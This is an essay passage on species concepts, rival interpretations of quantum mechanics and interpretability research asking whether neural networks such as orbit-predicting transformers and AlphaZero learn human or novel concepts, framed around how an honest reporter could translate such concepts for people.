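*The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) compares classifications of the same groups of organisms under a phylogenetic species concept and under other concepts. The phylogenetic classifications contained 48% more species, with smaller populations and ranges. The figure may not hold for life in general, since biologists are more likely to reclassify a group if they suspect it contains hidden variety. The difference can be far larger for a single group. According to the New York Times, a common freshwater shrimp, *Gammarus fossarum*, might be one species, 32 or 152, depending on how researchers classify differences in its DNA.

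When a species is divided into several, each has a smaller population and range and so looks more endangered. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* (Garnett and Christidis, 2007) points out that such divisions greatly increase the number of species that qualify as threatened. About 117,000 giraffes survive in Africa, and conservationists long classed them all as one vulnerable species. But giraffe DNA falls into four clusters, and the northern giraffe, counted separately, would be among the most threatened large mammals in the world. In 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main international list of threatened species, accepted the division into four.

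Biologists use different species concepts. Pušić, Gregorić and Franjević (2017), in *What do Biologists Make of the Species Problem?*, surveyed 193 biologists in Europe and the United States. About 32% mostly used the biological concept in their research, 17% the phylogenetic, and 12% none. Four in five thought that no single concept suits every branch of biology. The percentages are rough, because the respondents recruited one another and some skipped questions. But Stankowski and Ravinet (2021), in *Quantifying the use of species concepts*, also found that two researchers chosen at random will most likely disagree about what species are. Experience made no difference, but people who study the same organisms disagreed less, which suggests that the choice of concept depends partly on the work.

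### Barn owls on four lists

Birds are among the best-studied animals, yet until recently ornithologists kept four rival lists of all the world's species. *Measuring and explaining disagreement in bird taxonomy* (Conix, Cuypers and Pence, 2024) found that the lists differed on 38% of the 12,730 groups that at least one of them counted as a species. That is more than three times the disagreement earlier researchers had found by comparing names, because lists can use the same name for different groups of birds. All four lists included *Tyto alba*, the barn owl, for example, but they did not all apply the name to the same owls.

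| List | Species it recognised among these owls |
|---|---|
| BirdLife International | One, found almost worldwide |
| Clements | Two, with the owls of the Andaman Islands separate |
| Howard and Moore | Three, with the Andaman and Australian owls separate |
| International Ornithological Congress (IOC) | Four, covering the Old World, the Americas, the eastern owls and the Andaman Islands |

According to Conix and colleagues, the first three lists all follow the biological concept, yet they count one, two and three species. *Taxonomic disagreement about ranks in gray-area taxa*, a vignette study, gave taxonomists fictional borderline cases and found that they disagreed even when they had the same data. It found no evidence that their species concepts strongly influenced their decisions, and the kinds of data available seemed to matter more. The 38% therefore measures how often experts classify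 birds differently, and only part of it is due to their definitions of "species".

Conix and colleagues found that when biologists had studied a group more, the lists differed less on whether to rank it as a species or a subspecies, but just as much, or slightly more, on which birds belonged in it. In the cases the researchers checked by hand, the experts broadly agreed on the basic populations but not on how to combine them. This makes the lists much easier to translate than Ptolemy's astronomy, because anyone can state exactly what *Tyto alba* means on each list by naming the populations it includes. An online database, Avibase, gives each such grouping its own identifier.

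Ornithologists have since tried to agree on one list. *AviList*, which came out in June 2025, recognises 11,131 species and settled more than 1,000 conflicts between the older lists. Clements and the IOC have stopped revising their classifications separately, and BirdLife International is aligning its own with AviList. A committee debated and decided each discrepancy (AviList, 2026). Some decisions rested on new evidence, but the committee also had to vote, and its chair, Leslie Christidis, told The New York Times that "we're just trying to negotiate a peaceful system". The agreement is useful, but a vote can't show that the rejected classification was wrong about the birds.

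New differences between checklists have already appeared. In October 2026 the American Ornithological Society split the great egret into an American and an Old World species and the great horned owl into four species (*Split Decisions, With a First for Guatemala*, 2026). AviList still had a single great egret later that month, according to Birdfolio's *American Egret* (2026).

### Killer whales and the Endangered Species Act

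Much conservation law protects only species, so whether a population is protected can depend on the rank taxonomists give it. The US Endangered Species Act also covers subspecies and distinct populations of vertebrates, but the protection of one group of killer whales still depended on how biologists classified them.

The Southern Residents, then about 80 killer whales, spend much of the year off Washington State and British Columbia. In 2001, conservation groups asked the US government to protect them, and the National Marine Fisheries Service refused the next year. Its policy was to protect a population only if it was significant to the larger group it belonged to. The accepted classification put all the world's killer whales in one species, and the agency judged that losing these 80 would not matter enough to the species.

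But the Southern Residents belong to a type of killer whale that eats fish. Another type, the transients, hunts seals and other mammals in the same waters, and the two do not seem to interbreed. Both the biological and the ecological concept give reasons to separate them, though they look much alike. In 2003 a federal judge set aside the refusal because the agency had relied on a classification that the best available science suggested was wrong. The agency then compared the Southern Residents with the fish-eating whales of the North Pacific, which it treated as an unnamed subspecies. Losing 80 whales would matter much more to that smaller group, and in 2005 the agency listed the Southern Residents as endangered.

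### Many concepts, no concept or one

Kitcher, whose method for translating Priestley let one word refer to different things on different occasions, argued in 1984 that biology needs several species concepts. Some biologists want to explain what organisms have in common now, others want to trace their history, and no single classification serves both interests. He also held that the resulting groups are real. John Dupré went further. His "promiscuous realism" holds that there are many legitimate ways to sort living things, including some used by cooks and gardeners. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but a cook who keeps them apart from lilies is not mistaken about nature.

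Pluralism does not seem to imply that species do not really exist, though some critics, including the philosopher David Hull, have thought it does. The bears that can interbreed and the bears that hunt seals both exist, whichever group biologists call a species. A harder problem for pluralists is to explain why all these concepts count as concepts of *species*. Pušić and colleagues also say that the category may be incoherent if nobody can say what the concepts have in common. The problem is worst for Dupré, because he accepts so many ways of sorting organisms.

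Marc Ereshefsky accepted that the species category has no unity and proposed in 1992 that biologists replace the word "species" with more specific terms such as "biospecies", "phylospecies" and "ecospecies". On the strict reading, polar and brown bears would be one biospecies and two ecospecies, and the two statements would not conflict. But biologists often need a word for a group before they know which criteria it meets. The botanist Thomas Wells, for example, looks for plants that cluster together in both shape and DNA, and hopes to describe more than 100 new species a year before they die out. He doesn't have time to find out first whether each one interbreeds with its neighbours. Ereshefsky later accepted that there are practical reasons to keep the word "species", though he still doubted that it names a single category.

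The biologist Kevin de Queiroz thinks that the species category does have unity. His *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences* (2005) argues that all modern concepts treat species as separately evolving lineages, but differ over which further property a lineage must have to count as a species. He proposes to drop these further requirements and treat each property as evidence that a lineage is separate. In *Ernst Mayr and the modern concept of species*, he applies this to Mayr's definition, so that an inability to interbreed becomes something that species often acquire but do not need. Hey's *On the failure of modern species concepts* similarly argues that, in much of the debate, biologists have mistaken ways of identifying species for concepts of what species are.

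De Queiroz's view explains why the concepts often agree and when they disagree. After a lineage splits, the two new lineages may come to look different, live differently, lose the ability to interbreed and form separate branches on a tree built from their DNA. These changes take time and can happen in any order. Under every concept, there is one species before any of the changes and two after all of them. In between, the number depends on which change the concept uses as its test. The bears differed in appearance and way of life while they could still interbreed, whereas some lineages of *Gammarus fossarum* separated 25 million years ago and still look identical.

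In *Consensus and a Unified Species Paradigm*, Conix (2022) reports the usual objection from James Mallet and Ereshefsky that de Queiroz only moves the problem, since biologists must now choose the evidence for separate evolution instead of a definition. That choice is hard for bears, because lineages that occasionally exchange genes are neither fully separate nor fully merged. Conix replies that taxonomists who agree on the general idea can at least stop arguing about definitions and work on better tests, and many have done so. Citations of the lineage view have risen fairly steadily since 1998, though general biology textbooks still present it, if at all, as one concept among several. The lineage view is probably the best account of what the concepts have in common, but it does not determine how many species of bear there are.

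### What the asker wants to know

The question "Are these the same species?" therefore has a stable answer in many cases. A robin and a blackbird are different species by every criterion, so an informant can say so without knowing why someone is asking. For the two bears, the answer depends on the purpose of the question, which even an informant who knew every fact about bears would need to find out. A zookeeper who wonders whether a male and a female might produce cubs should hear that they might. A conservation manager should hear that the two need different plans, which is why the geneticist Beth Shapiro thinks it makes sense to call them distinct species.

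Biologists know that "species" has several meanings, whereas Newton had no reason to tell apart the two quantities that, on Field's account, his term "mass" partially denoted. The informant can therefore often avoid choosing a meaning by leaving out the word, and can tell both the zookeeper and the manager, "They can interbreed, but they live in different ways." The informant does have to choose when the asker needs a single verdict for a law or a total for a checklist. Each total depends on many such choices, and nobody can recover them from the number alone.

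Knowing the purpose may not be enough either. The ornithologists behind three of the bird lists shared a general purpose and a species concept but still divided the barn owls differently. An informant might also have to ask how much interbreeding the asker will ignore, and the asker may never have thought about it.

Christiano and colleagues set aside questions whose answer would be unclear even to someone who knew everything that had happened. The species example suggests that people cannot identify such questions by their wording, because the same sentence is clear when it is about robins and blackbirds but unclear when it is about bears. A reporter would have to distinguish them case by case and indicate when it needed to know more about what the questioner wanted.

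It would also have to distinguish the asker's purpose from the answer the asker hopes for. Garnett and Christidis ask whether the wish to protect animals has influenced how biologists classify them. The vignette study found no strong effect, but the temptation is easy to see. A campaigner for the northern giraffe may have a good reason to ask whether it is genetically distinct rather than whether it could interbreed with other giraffes, but the answer to that question still depends on the giraffes' DNA.

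## Quantum mechanics and the lack of agreement on what it describes

Physicists agree on how to calculate with quantum mechanics, and its predictions are among the best tested in science. But a century after Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger worked out the mathematics, physicists still disagree about what it describes, if anything. By contrast, biologists who disagree about whether polar bears and brown bears are one species can still agree on what each bear is and does. Physicists have translated quantum mechanics, a theory in current use, into several conflicting sets of statements about things.

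### One neutron and two paths

Suppose that a physicist sends neutrons, one at a time, into a device that offers each an upper path and a lower path. Quantum mechanics represents a neutron by a *state*, or wave function, which gives each possibility a number called an amplitude. Let the state be

0.6 |upper⟩ + 0.8 |lower⟩.

The *Born rule*, named after Max Born, turns amplitudes into probabilities by squaring them. (Amplitudes can be complex numbers, in which case the rule squares their size.) If the physicist puts a detector on each path, the upper one clicks for 0.6², or 36%, of the neutrons and the lower one for 0.8², or 64%. The two detectors never both click for the same neutron.

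It is tempting to conclude that 36% of the neutrons take the upper path whether or not anyone looks. To test this, the physicist removes the detectors and joins the paths at a second device with two exits, A and B, which works as follows:

|upper⟩ → 0.6 |A⟩ + 0.8 |B⟩

|lower⟩ → 0.8 |A⟩ − 0.6 |B⟩.

No neutrons leave by B, because the amplitudes from the two paths are added before they are squared, and for B they sum to 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Physicists call this *interference*. If each neutron took one path and the other path made no difference, the share leaving by B would be 0.36 × 0.64 + 0.64 × 0.36, or about 46%. That share does leave by B if the physicist puts back detectors that let the neutrons through.

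The trouble starts with the detectors. Schrödinger's equation, which governs how states change, should apply to a detector as well as to a neutron, since both consist of the same kinds of particles. A good detector reads "upper" for a neutron on the upper path and "lower" for one on the lower path. It then follows from the equation that the neutron and detector together end up in the state

0.6 |upper, reads "upper"⟩ + 0.8 |lower, reads "lower"⟩.

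Nothing in this state favours one reading, yet the physicist sees only one. Textbooks add a second rule, that a measurement makes the state *collapse* to a single term, with probabilities given by the Born rule. This rule works very well in practice. The *measurement problem* is that there is no agreement on which physical processes count as measurements, or on why they should be exempt from the equation.

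### Five answers to one question

Now suppose that there are no detectors on the paths, a neutron leaves by A, and somebody asks which path it took. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, describes five broad ways of interpreting the theory:

- The *Copenhagen view* grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Heisenberg in the 1920s. Its supporters hold that a particle has no definite position until someone measures it, and they treat the experimenter and equipment as separate from the quantum system.
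- *Many worlds*, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, does without collapse. The state is real, and each term in the combined state above describes an actual course of events, or branch, with its own copy of the physicist.
- *Pilot-wave theory*, which Louis de Broglie suggested in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, adds particles that always have definite positions. The wave function guides them.
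- *Collapse theories* date from the 1980s and change Schrödinger's equation so that states sometimes collapse by themselves. In the best-known version, a single particle does this about once in 300 million years. But one collapse is enough to fix the position of a whole pointer, so a pointer made of 10²³ particles settles within about a tenth of a microsecond.
- On *information views*, the state represents what somebody knows or expects. For QBists, it holds only for the person who uses it. In relational quantum mechanics, which Carlo Rovelli outlined in 1996, it describes how one system stands to another.

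| View | Path with no detectors | Path when the upper detector clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | The question has no answer | Upper |
| Many worlds | Both | Upper in this branch, lower in another |
| Pilot-wave | One of the two, but nobody can check without spoiling the interference; the wave took both | Upper |
| Collapse | Both, almost certainly | Upper |
| Information | The state does not describe a route | Upper, for whoever has the result |

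Biologists could remove an apparent conflict about bears by writing "one biospecies" and "two ecospecies". New labels would not help in quantum mechanics, because supporters of pilot-wave theory think there is a small object on one of the paths and supporters of many worlds think there isn't. The physicist Valentini sides with pilot-wave theory in *Schrödinger’s blunder created the quantum measurement problem*. In his view, de Broglie's theory had both waves and particles, and the measurement problem began when Schrödinger kept only the waves.

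### Which answers experiments could test

Collapse theories change the predictions of quantum mechanics, so they are rivals to it as much as translations of it. If a large enough object could take both paths, its state would collapse on the way and the interference would disappear, whereas under the ordinary equation the interference should persist. Experiments have so far found no sign of a departure from the ordinary equation's predictions.

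Pilot-wave theory gives the same statistics as the Born rule if the particles start out distributed according to that rule. In 2025, physicists who had measured how fast particles tunnel through a barrier argued that the speed did not fit the theory. Wogan (2026) reports in *Experiment that may or may not disprove Bohmian mechanics* that the debate was still going on a year later.

Many worlds and the Copenhagen view make the same predictions for every experiment that anyone can now perform. In principle, a physicist could reverse the detector's response, erase every trace of its reading, and then send the neutron through the second device. No neutrons would leave by B if the state never collapsed, but 46% would if a real collapse had happened at the detector. Supporters of the Copenhagen view need not place the collapse at the detector, however, and many of them regard it as a change in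 information instead of a physical event.

Experiments have ruled out some translations. The physicist John Bell showed that a certain combination of four correlations between two separated particles cannot exceed 2 if each particle responds only to its surroundings and to causes it shares with the other, and if experimenters choose their measurement settings freely. Quantum mechanics predicts values up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments support its predictions. Pilot-wave theory is still possible because it includes influences that act instantly at a distance, and many worlds is too because it doesn't limit each measurement to one result. Quine's claim that several translations may fit all the evidence is nearly true of those that remain.

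### What decoherence does

*Decoherence* is why nobody sees interference between a table here and a table there. In this process, a system's surroundings come to carry a record of its state, which stops the alternative states from interfering. Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, describes the surroundings as in effect measuring the system much faster than the system changes.

The neutron shows how this works. Let *s* be a number for how alike the surroundings are in the two cases, from 1 if the two paths leave them identical to 0 if they leave perfectly distinguishable traces. In the simplest case, the probability that the neutron leaves by B is

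P(B) = 0.46 × (1 − *s*).

If each stray molecule that bounces off the neutron multiplies *s* by 0.9, then after 50 molecules *s* is about 0.005, and P(B) is within 0.3 percentage points of its value with detectors in place. Far more than 50 molecules hit a table in any instant, so its interference becomes undetectable almost at once, though it never reaches exactly zero.

Some physicists think decoherence solves the measurement problem for all practical purposes, an attitude Bell abbreviated to "FAPP". But decoherence only adds the surroundings to the combined state, which still contains both terms. *Revisiting the Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) makes the same objection, that decoherence explains why the alternatives no longer interfere but not why one of them happens. Wallace agrees that decoherence can't supply a law of collapse, because it is only approximate and happens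 in too many different ways to single out one set of alternatives.

### Getting tables and pointers back

Bohr held, in a sentence that Bell quotes, that "the account of all evidence must be expressed in classical terms". He did not try to derive pointers from quantum theory. On this view, a physicist reports that a needle points to 3 as anyone would report the position of a chair, and uses the quantum state only to calculate how likely that reading was. The physicist resembles Kuhn's bilinguals, who keep two vocabularies apart and remember which one they are using. This approach lets physicists state their results without saying what a needle is in quantum terms.

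In a 1975 talk printed in *An Exchange on Local Beables* (Bell, Clauser and colleagues), Bell proposed to put the classical terms into the mathematics, "and not relegate them entirely to the surrounding talk". Physicists call the quantities they can measure "observables", but Bell complained that it is hard to say exactly which processes are observations. He coined *beable* for whatever exists according to a theory. The beables must include the settings of knobs and switches, the currents in coils and the readings of instruments. A *local* beable belongs to a limited region of space and time. An instrument reading is local in this sense, unlike total energy. Pilot-wave theory meets Bell's demand easily, because an instrument's needle is made of particles and the theory gives those particles positions.

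It is harder to see how a wave function alone could meet it. The wave function of two neutrons gives an amplitude for every combination of their positions, which takes six coordinates. For *N* particles it takes 3*N*. The philosopher David Albert proposed in 1996 that the wave function is a physical field in a real space with 3*N* dimensions, and that our three-dimensional world is "flatly illusory". Myrvold traces the idea to remarks that Bell made in lectures but never printed. *Wave Function Realism and the Mathematization of Nature* (2026) sets out the choice between Albert's early position and his later one, on which the three-dimensional world is real but emerges from something more basic. It also quotes Peter Lewis, who argues that the world is three-dimensional and the extra dimensions are the illusion.

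The early position undermines itself if taken literally. Sider points out in *3D in high-D* that all the evidence for quantum mechanics consists of pointer positions, computer readouts and the like. If every statement about pointers were false, nobody would have any reason to believe the theory. So a defender of the high-dimensional view has to explain how "the pointer is at 3" can be true.

The usual explanation relies on the laws. The force between two particles typically depends on the distance between them,

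*r* = √((*x*₁ − *x*₄)² + (*x*₂ − *x*₅)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₆)²),

which treats the first three coordinates as one group and the last three as another. The six-dimensional world therefore behaves as though two things were moving about in three dimensions. *Realism about the Wave Function* (2018) suggests that ordinary objects might emerge in this way. Sider argues that the translation then has to go sentence by sentence. Nothing in the high-dimensional space is a rock, so no expression there can replace the word "rock", but "there is a rock" can be true because of a fact about that whole space. If he is right, a translation can exist without a dictionary. Someone who searched the theory for the part that means "rock" would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that it left rocks out.

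*The Point of Primitive Ontology* (2022) calls it hopeless to define the whole three-dimensional world in the language of the wave function and recommends starting with particles in ordinary space. The dispute is partly over whether anything that behaves exactly like a table is a table.

Wallace thinks it is. Tigers are real patterns in what the basic equations of physics describe, although they do not appear in the equations themselves. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test that a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. Decoherence makes such patterns stable by dividing the quantum state into parts that hardly affect one another. In each part, objects move almost exactly as classical physics predicts. A pointer is one such pattern. After the neutron experiment, one part has a pointer at one reading and another part has a pointer at the other. Nothing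 in the equation favours either, so Wallace concludes that both are real.

Wallace replies to the complaint that this gives only a simulation of a classical world by saying that people know their own world through its structure too, and cannot just assume that it is made of something else. That seems a fair defence of treating tables as real, but probability is harder to account for. *One world versus many* (2009) discusses an objection from the physicist Wojciech Zurek, that Wallace's account is circular. Wallace has to treat very small amplitudes as negligible to pick out the stable patterns, and the usual reason for doing so is the Born rule, so he can't then derive that rule from the behaviour of people inside those patterns.

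Wallace's account also leaves some natural questions unanswered. The branches that contain a pointer at "upper" have a combined weight of 0.36, but nobody can say how many there are, because they have no precise boundaries. He also does not think that any mechanical procedure applied to the microscopic facts could show what patterns to look for. Somebody has to think of tigers first and then find that the idea works. Similarly, if a neural network has a concept that nobody has thought of, researchers may have to think of it before they can find it.

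### What physicists choose

Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger (2013), in *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*, polled 33 people at a 2011 conference in Austria, who could choose more than one answer. Of these, 42% chose the Copenhagen view, 18% chose many worlds and none chose pilot-wave theory. Only a quarter considered the measurement problem a severe difficulty. The results of such small polls depend heavily on who takes part, as Schlosshauer and colleagues acknowledged. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) describes a later poll, with 30 answers to the question, in which pilot-wave theory got 23%.

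In 2025 the journal *Nature* ran a much larger survey. It emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, also invited people at a centenary meeting on the German island of Heligoland, and received 1,101 replies. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,675 replies to an open online poll that the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* ran from July to September 2025.

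| Preferred view | *Nature* | *Physics Magazine* |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | 35.7% |
| Information | 17%, plus 4% relational | 9.2% (QBism only) |
| Many worlds | 15% | 11.0% |
| Pilot-wave | 7% | 5.8% |
| Collapse | 4% | 6.5% |

Neither survey used a random sample, but their results for the Copenhagen view are close. *Nature*'s survey mistakenly listed many worlds together with another interpretation, consistent histories, which may partly explain the difference in the many-worlds results. In the *Physics Magazine* poll, 5.2% chose consistent histories as a separate option, and 13.4% had no opinion.

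*Nature* also asked how confident people were in their preferred interpretation, and only 24% thought it was correct. The rest called it adequate, just the best they knew of, or a useful tool in some situations. People who chose the same label often meant different things by it. Among supporters of the Copenhagen view, 29% thought the wave function represents something real, while 63% thought it gives only information about likely results.

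The survey included a version of the question about paths, asking whether an unobserved electron goes through both of two slits in a screen. Scientific American's reprint of Gibney's article, *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, reports that 31% said yes, 14% said no and 48% called the question meaningless. Many respondents expect the disagreement to end, since 58% thought experiments would help decide between interpretations and three-quarters expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics.

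### Where the translations agree

Physicists wrote quantum theory, can inspect every step of it, and can use it to predict the results of the neutron experiment precisely. They still can't agree on which path the neutron took. So even a complete understanding of how a trained network makes its predictions might not tell researchers how to answer every question in ordinary words. An honest reporter asked about the neutron could give the frequencies with and without detectors, and add that these don't determine which path the neutron took. If it answered "both" or "neither", it would be choosing an interpretation for the person who asked.

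Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics describes would still agree that the upper detector clicked, how the equipment was set, and how often each result came up. They disagree about what happened before the click and what lies behind it. Physicists would also agree on whether a diamond is on its pedestal, because a diamond is large and warm enough for decoherence to act on it almost instantly.

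Under some interpretations, even the line in the notebook needs qualifying. A supporter of many worlds would say it is true in one branch, and that in another a copy of the physicist has correctly written "lower". This makes little practical difference, because everyone either copy can talk to will agree with what that copy wrote.

On views that tie facts to observers, two people can differ about whether a detector has clicked. In a thought experiment that the physicist Eugene Wigner made famous in 1961, a friend sits in a perfectly sealed laboratory and sees the upper detector click. Outside, a physicist applies Schrödinger's equation to the whole laboratory and gets a state in which the friend has seen "upper" in one term and "lower" in the other. In relational quantum mechanics, the click is a fact relative to the friend but not yet to the physicist. The philosopher Blackshaw, in *Many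 minds, not many worlds, constitute quantum reality*, similarly holds that Schrödinger's cat, shut in a box with a poison that a quantum event may release, can be alive from one perspective and dead from another. On such views, even "the detector clicked" is incomplete unless it specifies for whom. But the physicist and the friend could differ only while no trace of the result had left the laboratory, and nobody can seal a room containing a person that well.

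## Evidence about concepts that AI systems have and people lack

Physicists wrote quantum mechanics themselves, though they disagree about what it describes. Because nobody writes the theory inside a trained neural network, researchers have to work out from the network's behaviour and internal activity which concepts it uses, if any. This is easiest in subjects where people already have good concepts for comparison. Planetary motion has been a favourite test because Copernicus, Kepler and Newton each described it differently.

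### Networks that recovered known variables

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built SciNet, a network whose first part compresses observations into a few numbers and whose second part answers questions using only those numbers. In one test, the observations were the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from the earth, simulated for every week of Copernicus's lifetime. SciNet had to predict the later directions from two stored numbers, which it could update only by adding a constant to each every week.

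Seen from the earth, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, so its direction doesn't change steadily. Seen from the sun, on the circular orbits in the simulation, the earth and Mars each move through a fixed angle every week. SciNet's two numbers were mixtures of these sun-centred angles, although its data contained only earth-centred ones. But this result depended largely on the restriction to adding a constant. Iten and colleagues imposed it because physicists usually prefer variables that change in a simple way, so it helped the network find variables that physicists would like.

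Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, used video to study systems for which nobody has a list of variables, such as a lava lamp and a fire. One video frame of a swinging pendulum contains 49,152 numbers, but two numbers, such as its angle and how fast the angle is changing, are enough to describe its motion. Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frames, then estimated how many independent variables its internal states contained. They used the fact that if the states vary in *d* independent ways, the number of states within a small distance *r* of a given one grows in proportion to *r*ᵈ. A second network then compressed the states into that many numbers.

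A later study, *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), compared this method with a new one. Both gave about 2.2 variables for the single pendulum, close to the true figure of 2, and about 5 for the lava lamp. For the fire, one gave about 8 and the other about 10. Identifying the variables is harder than counting them. Chen and colleagues point out that a pendulum's kinetic and potential energy could replace its angle and speed. The variables from the original method jumped abruptly during a video, while those from the newer method changed smoothly and looked more like the ones physicists use. For the lava lamp, there is no human list of variables to compare them with.

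### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict accurately without having found the underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to continue a list of planetary positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

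Newton's law says that the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that already represents this force should need only a few examples to predict it. Vafa and colleagues gave their network 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. When a model was given the true masses, velocities and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

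The same researchers studied networks trained to continue games of Othello, a board game in which players place tiles on a grid. When they trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some squares wrong but still allowed exactly the right legal next moves. The network had kept enough information about the board to continue the game. No Othello player would normally group positions by which moves they allow, but the idea is easy to explain once somebody has found it.

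Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the form of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, so it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues entered positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network received and used probes to look for weighted sums of its internal values that tracked either the force or the shape of the orbit. In the table, 1 is a perfect fit.

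| Positions the network could see | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to have done what Kepler did, fitting an ellipse to the path and continuing it. Two positions are too few for that, but they are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step Δ*t*, roughly,

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

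A network that accurately predicts a planet's next position from the last two has more or less computed its acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force.

The networks that saw more positions made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's concepts over Newton's. It is encouraging that both sets of concepts are human, but Liu and colleagues found them by looking for them. They acknowledge that researchers must know in advance what to look for when they use a probe. Their reply also doesn't answer one of Vafa and colleagues' objections, that researchers may be able to read several different pictures of the world from the same network, and a probe can't show which one the network uses. Since Liu and colleagues kept the sun's mass fixed, their networks never had to learn how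 the force depends on it.

### Whether different models converge

If some concepts fit the world better than others, models trained separately should come to share them. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that this is happening, even between image models and language models, and called the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis. To test it, researchers can take 1,000 captioned pictures and list, for each picture, the 10 others that an image model represents most similarly. They then do the same for the captions with a language model. The score is the average overlap between a picture's list and its caption's list, and unrelated models would score about 1%.

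Other scores compare all the distances between items at once, and these can mislead. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of these scores rise as models use more numbers to represent each item, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. There are 100 pairs of layers to compare between two 10-layer models and 1,600 between two 40-layer models, so larger models are more likely to match by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by pairing items at random, recomputing the best score many times, and counting only similarity above what chance produced. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall scores disappeared. Models still agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart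 those neighbours were.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbour score ignored distances and covered only small groups, while the overall scores used distances and covered all the items. The paper introduced an overall score that ignores distances. It connects all the items in each model by the shortest possible set of links and counts how many links the two models share. By this score too, more capable models generally agreed more. As the distances were required to match more closely, the agreement weakened and the advantage of more capable models shrank. Models seem to be converging on which items go together, both locally and across the whole range, but much less on how alike the items are.

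AI models used in science provide similar evidence. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. It found significant similarities between the representations of models that received quite different descriptions of matter, such as strings of symbols and three-dimensional coordinates.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that they agree with people, since they could all share a concept that we lack. Models may also agree with us only because they learned from text and pictures that people made. Chess offers a cleaner test because AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be read from its network with good accuracy, so some of our concepts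 must be useful to any strong player.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may have concepts that human players lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to people. They first ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the network's representations of positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and those of positions from human games varied in 7,857. The raw positions showed no such gap (728 and 730), which suggested that the network represented something in AlphaZero's play that human play did not contain.

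AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations, and the method for extracting concepts uses both:

1. Take positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero, of slightly different strength, disagree about the best move. These positions are likely to involve advanced ideas.
2. For each position, compare the continuation that AlphaZero prefers with several worse ones. Find a direction in the network's internal space along which the preferred continuation scores higher at each step, using as few of the network's internal values as possible. (For plans that avoid something, it should score lower.) This direction is the candidate concept.
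3. Find other positions in which the same direction separates a good continuation from a worse one. These serve as examples of the concept.
4. Check that the concept is teachable. Train an early version of AlphaZero, which agrees with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the examples, and test it on examples it has not seen. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. Check that the concept is new, by testing whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduce the direction more closely than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of those that were left.

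About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both checks. The early versions learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so the examples shared something a network could learn.

The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

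| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

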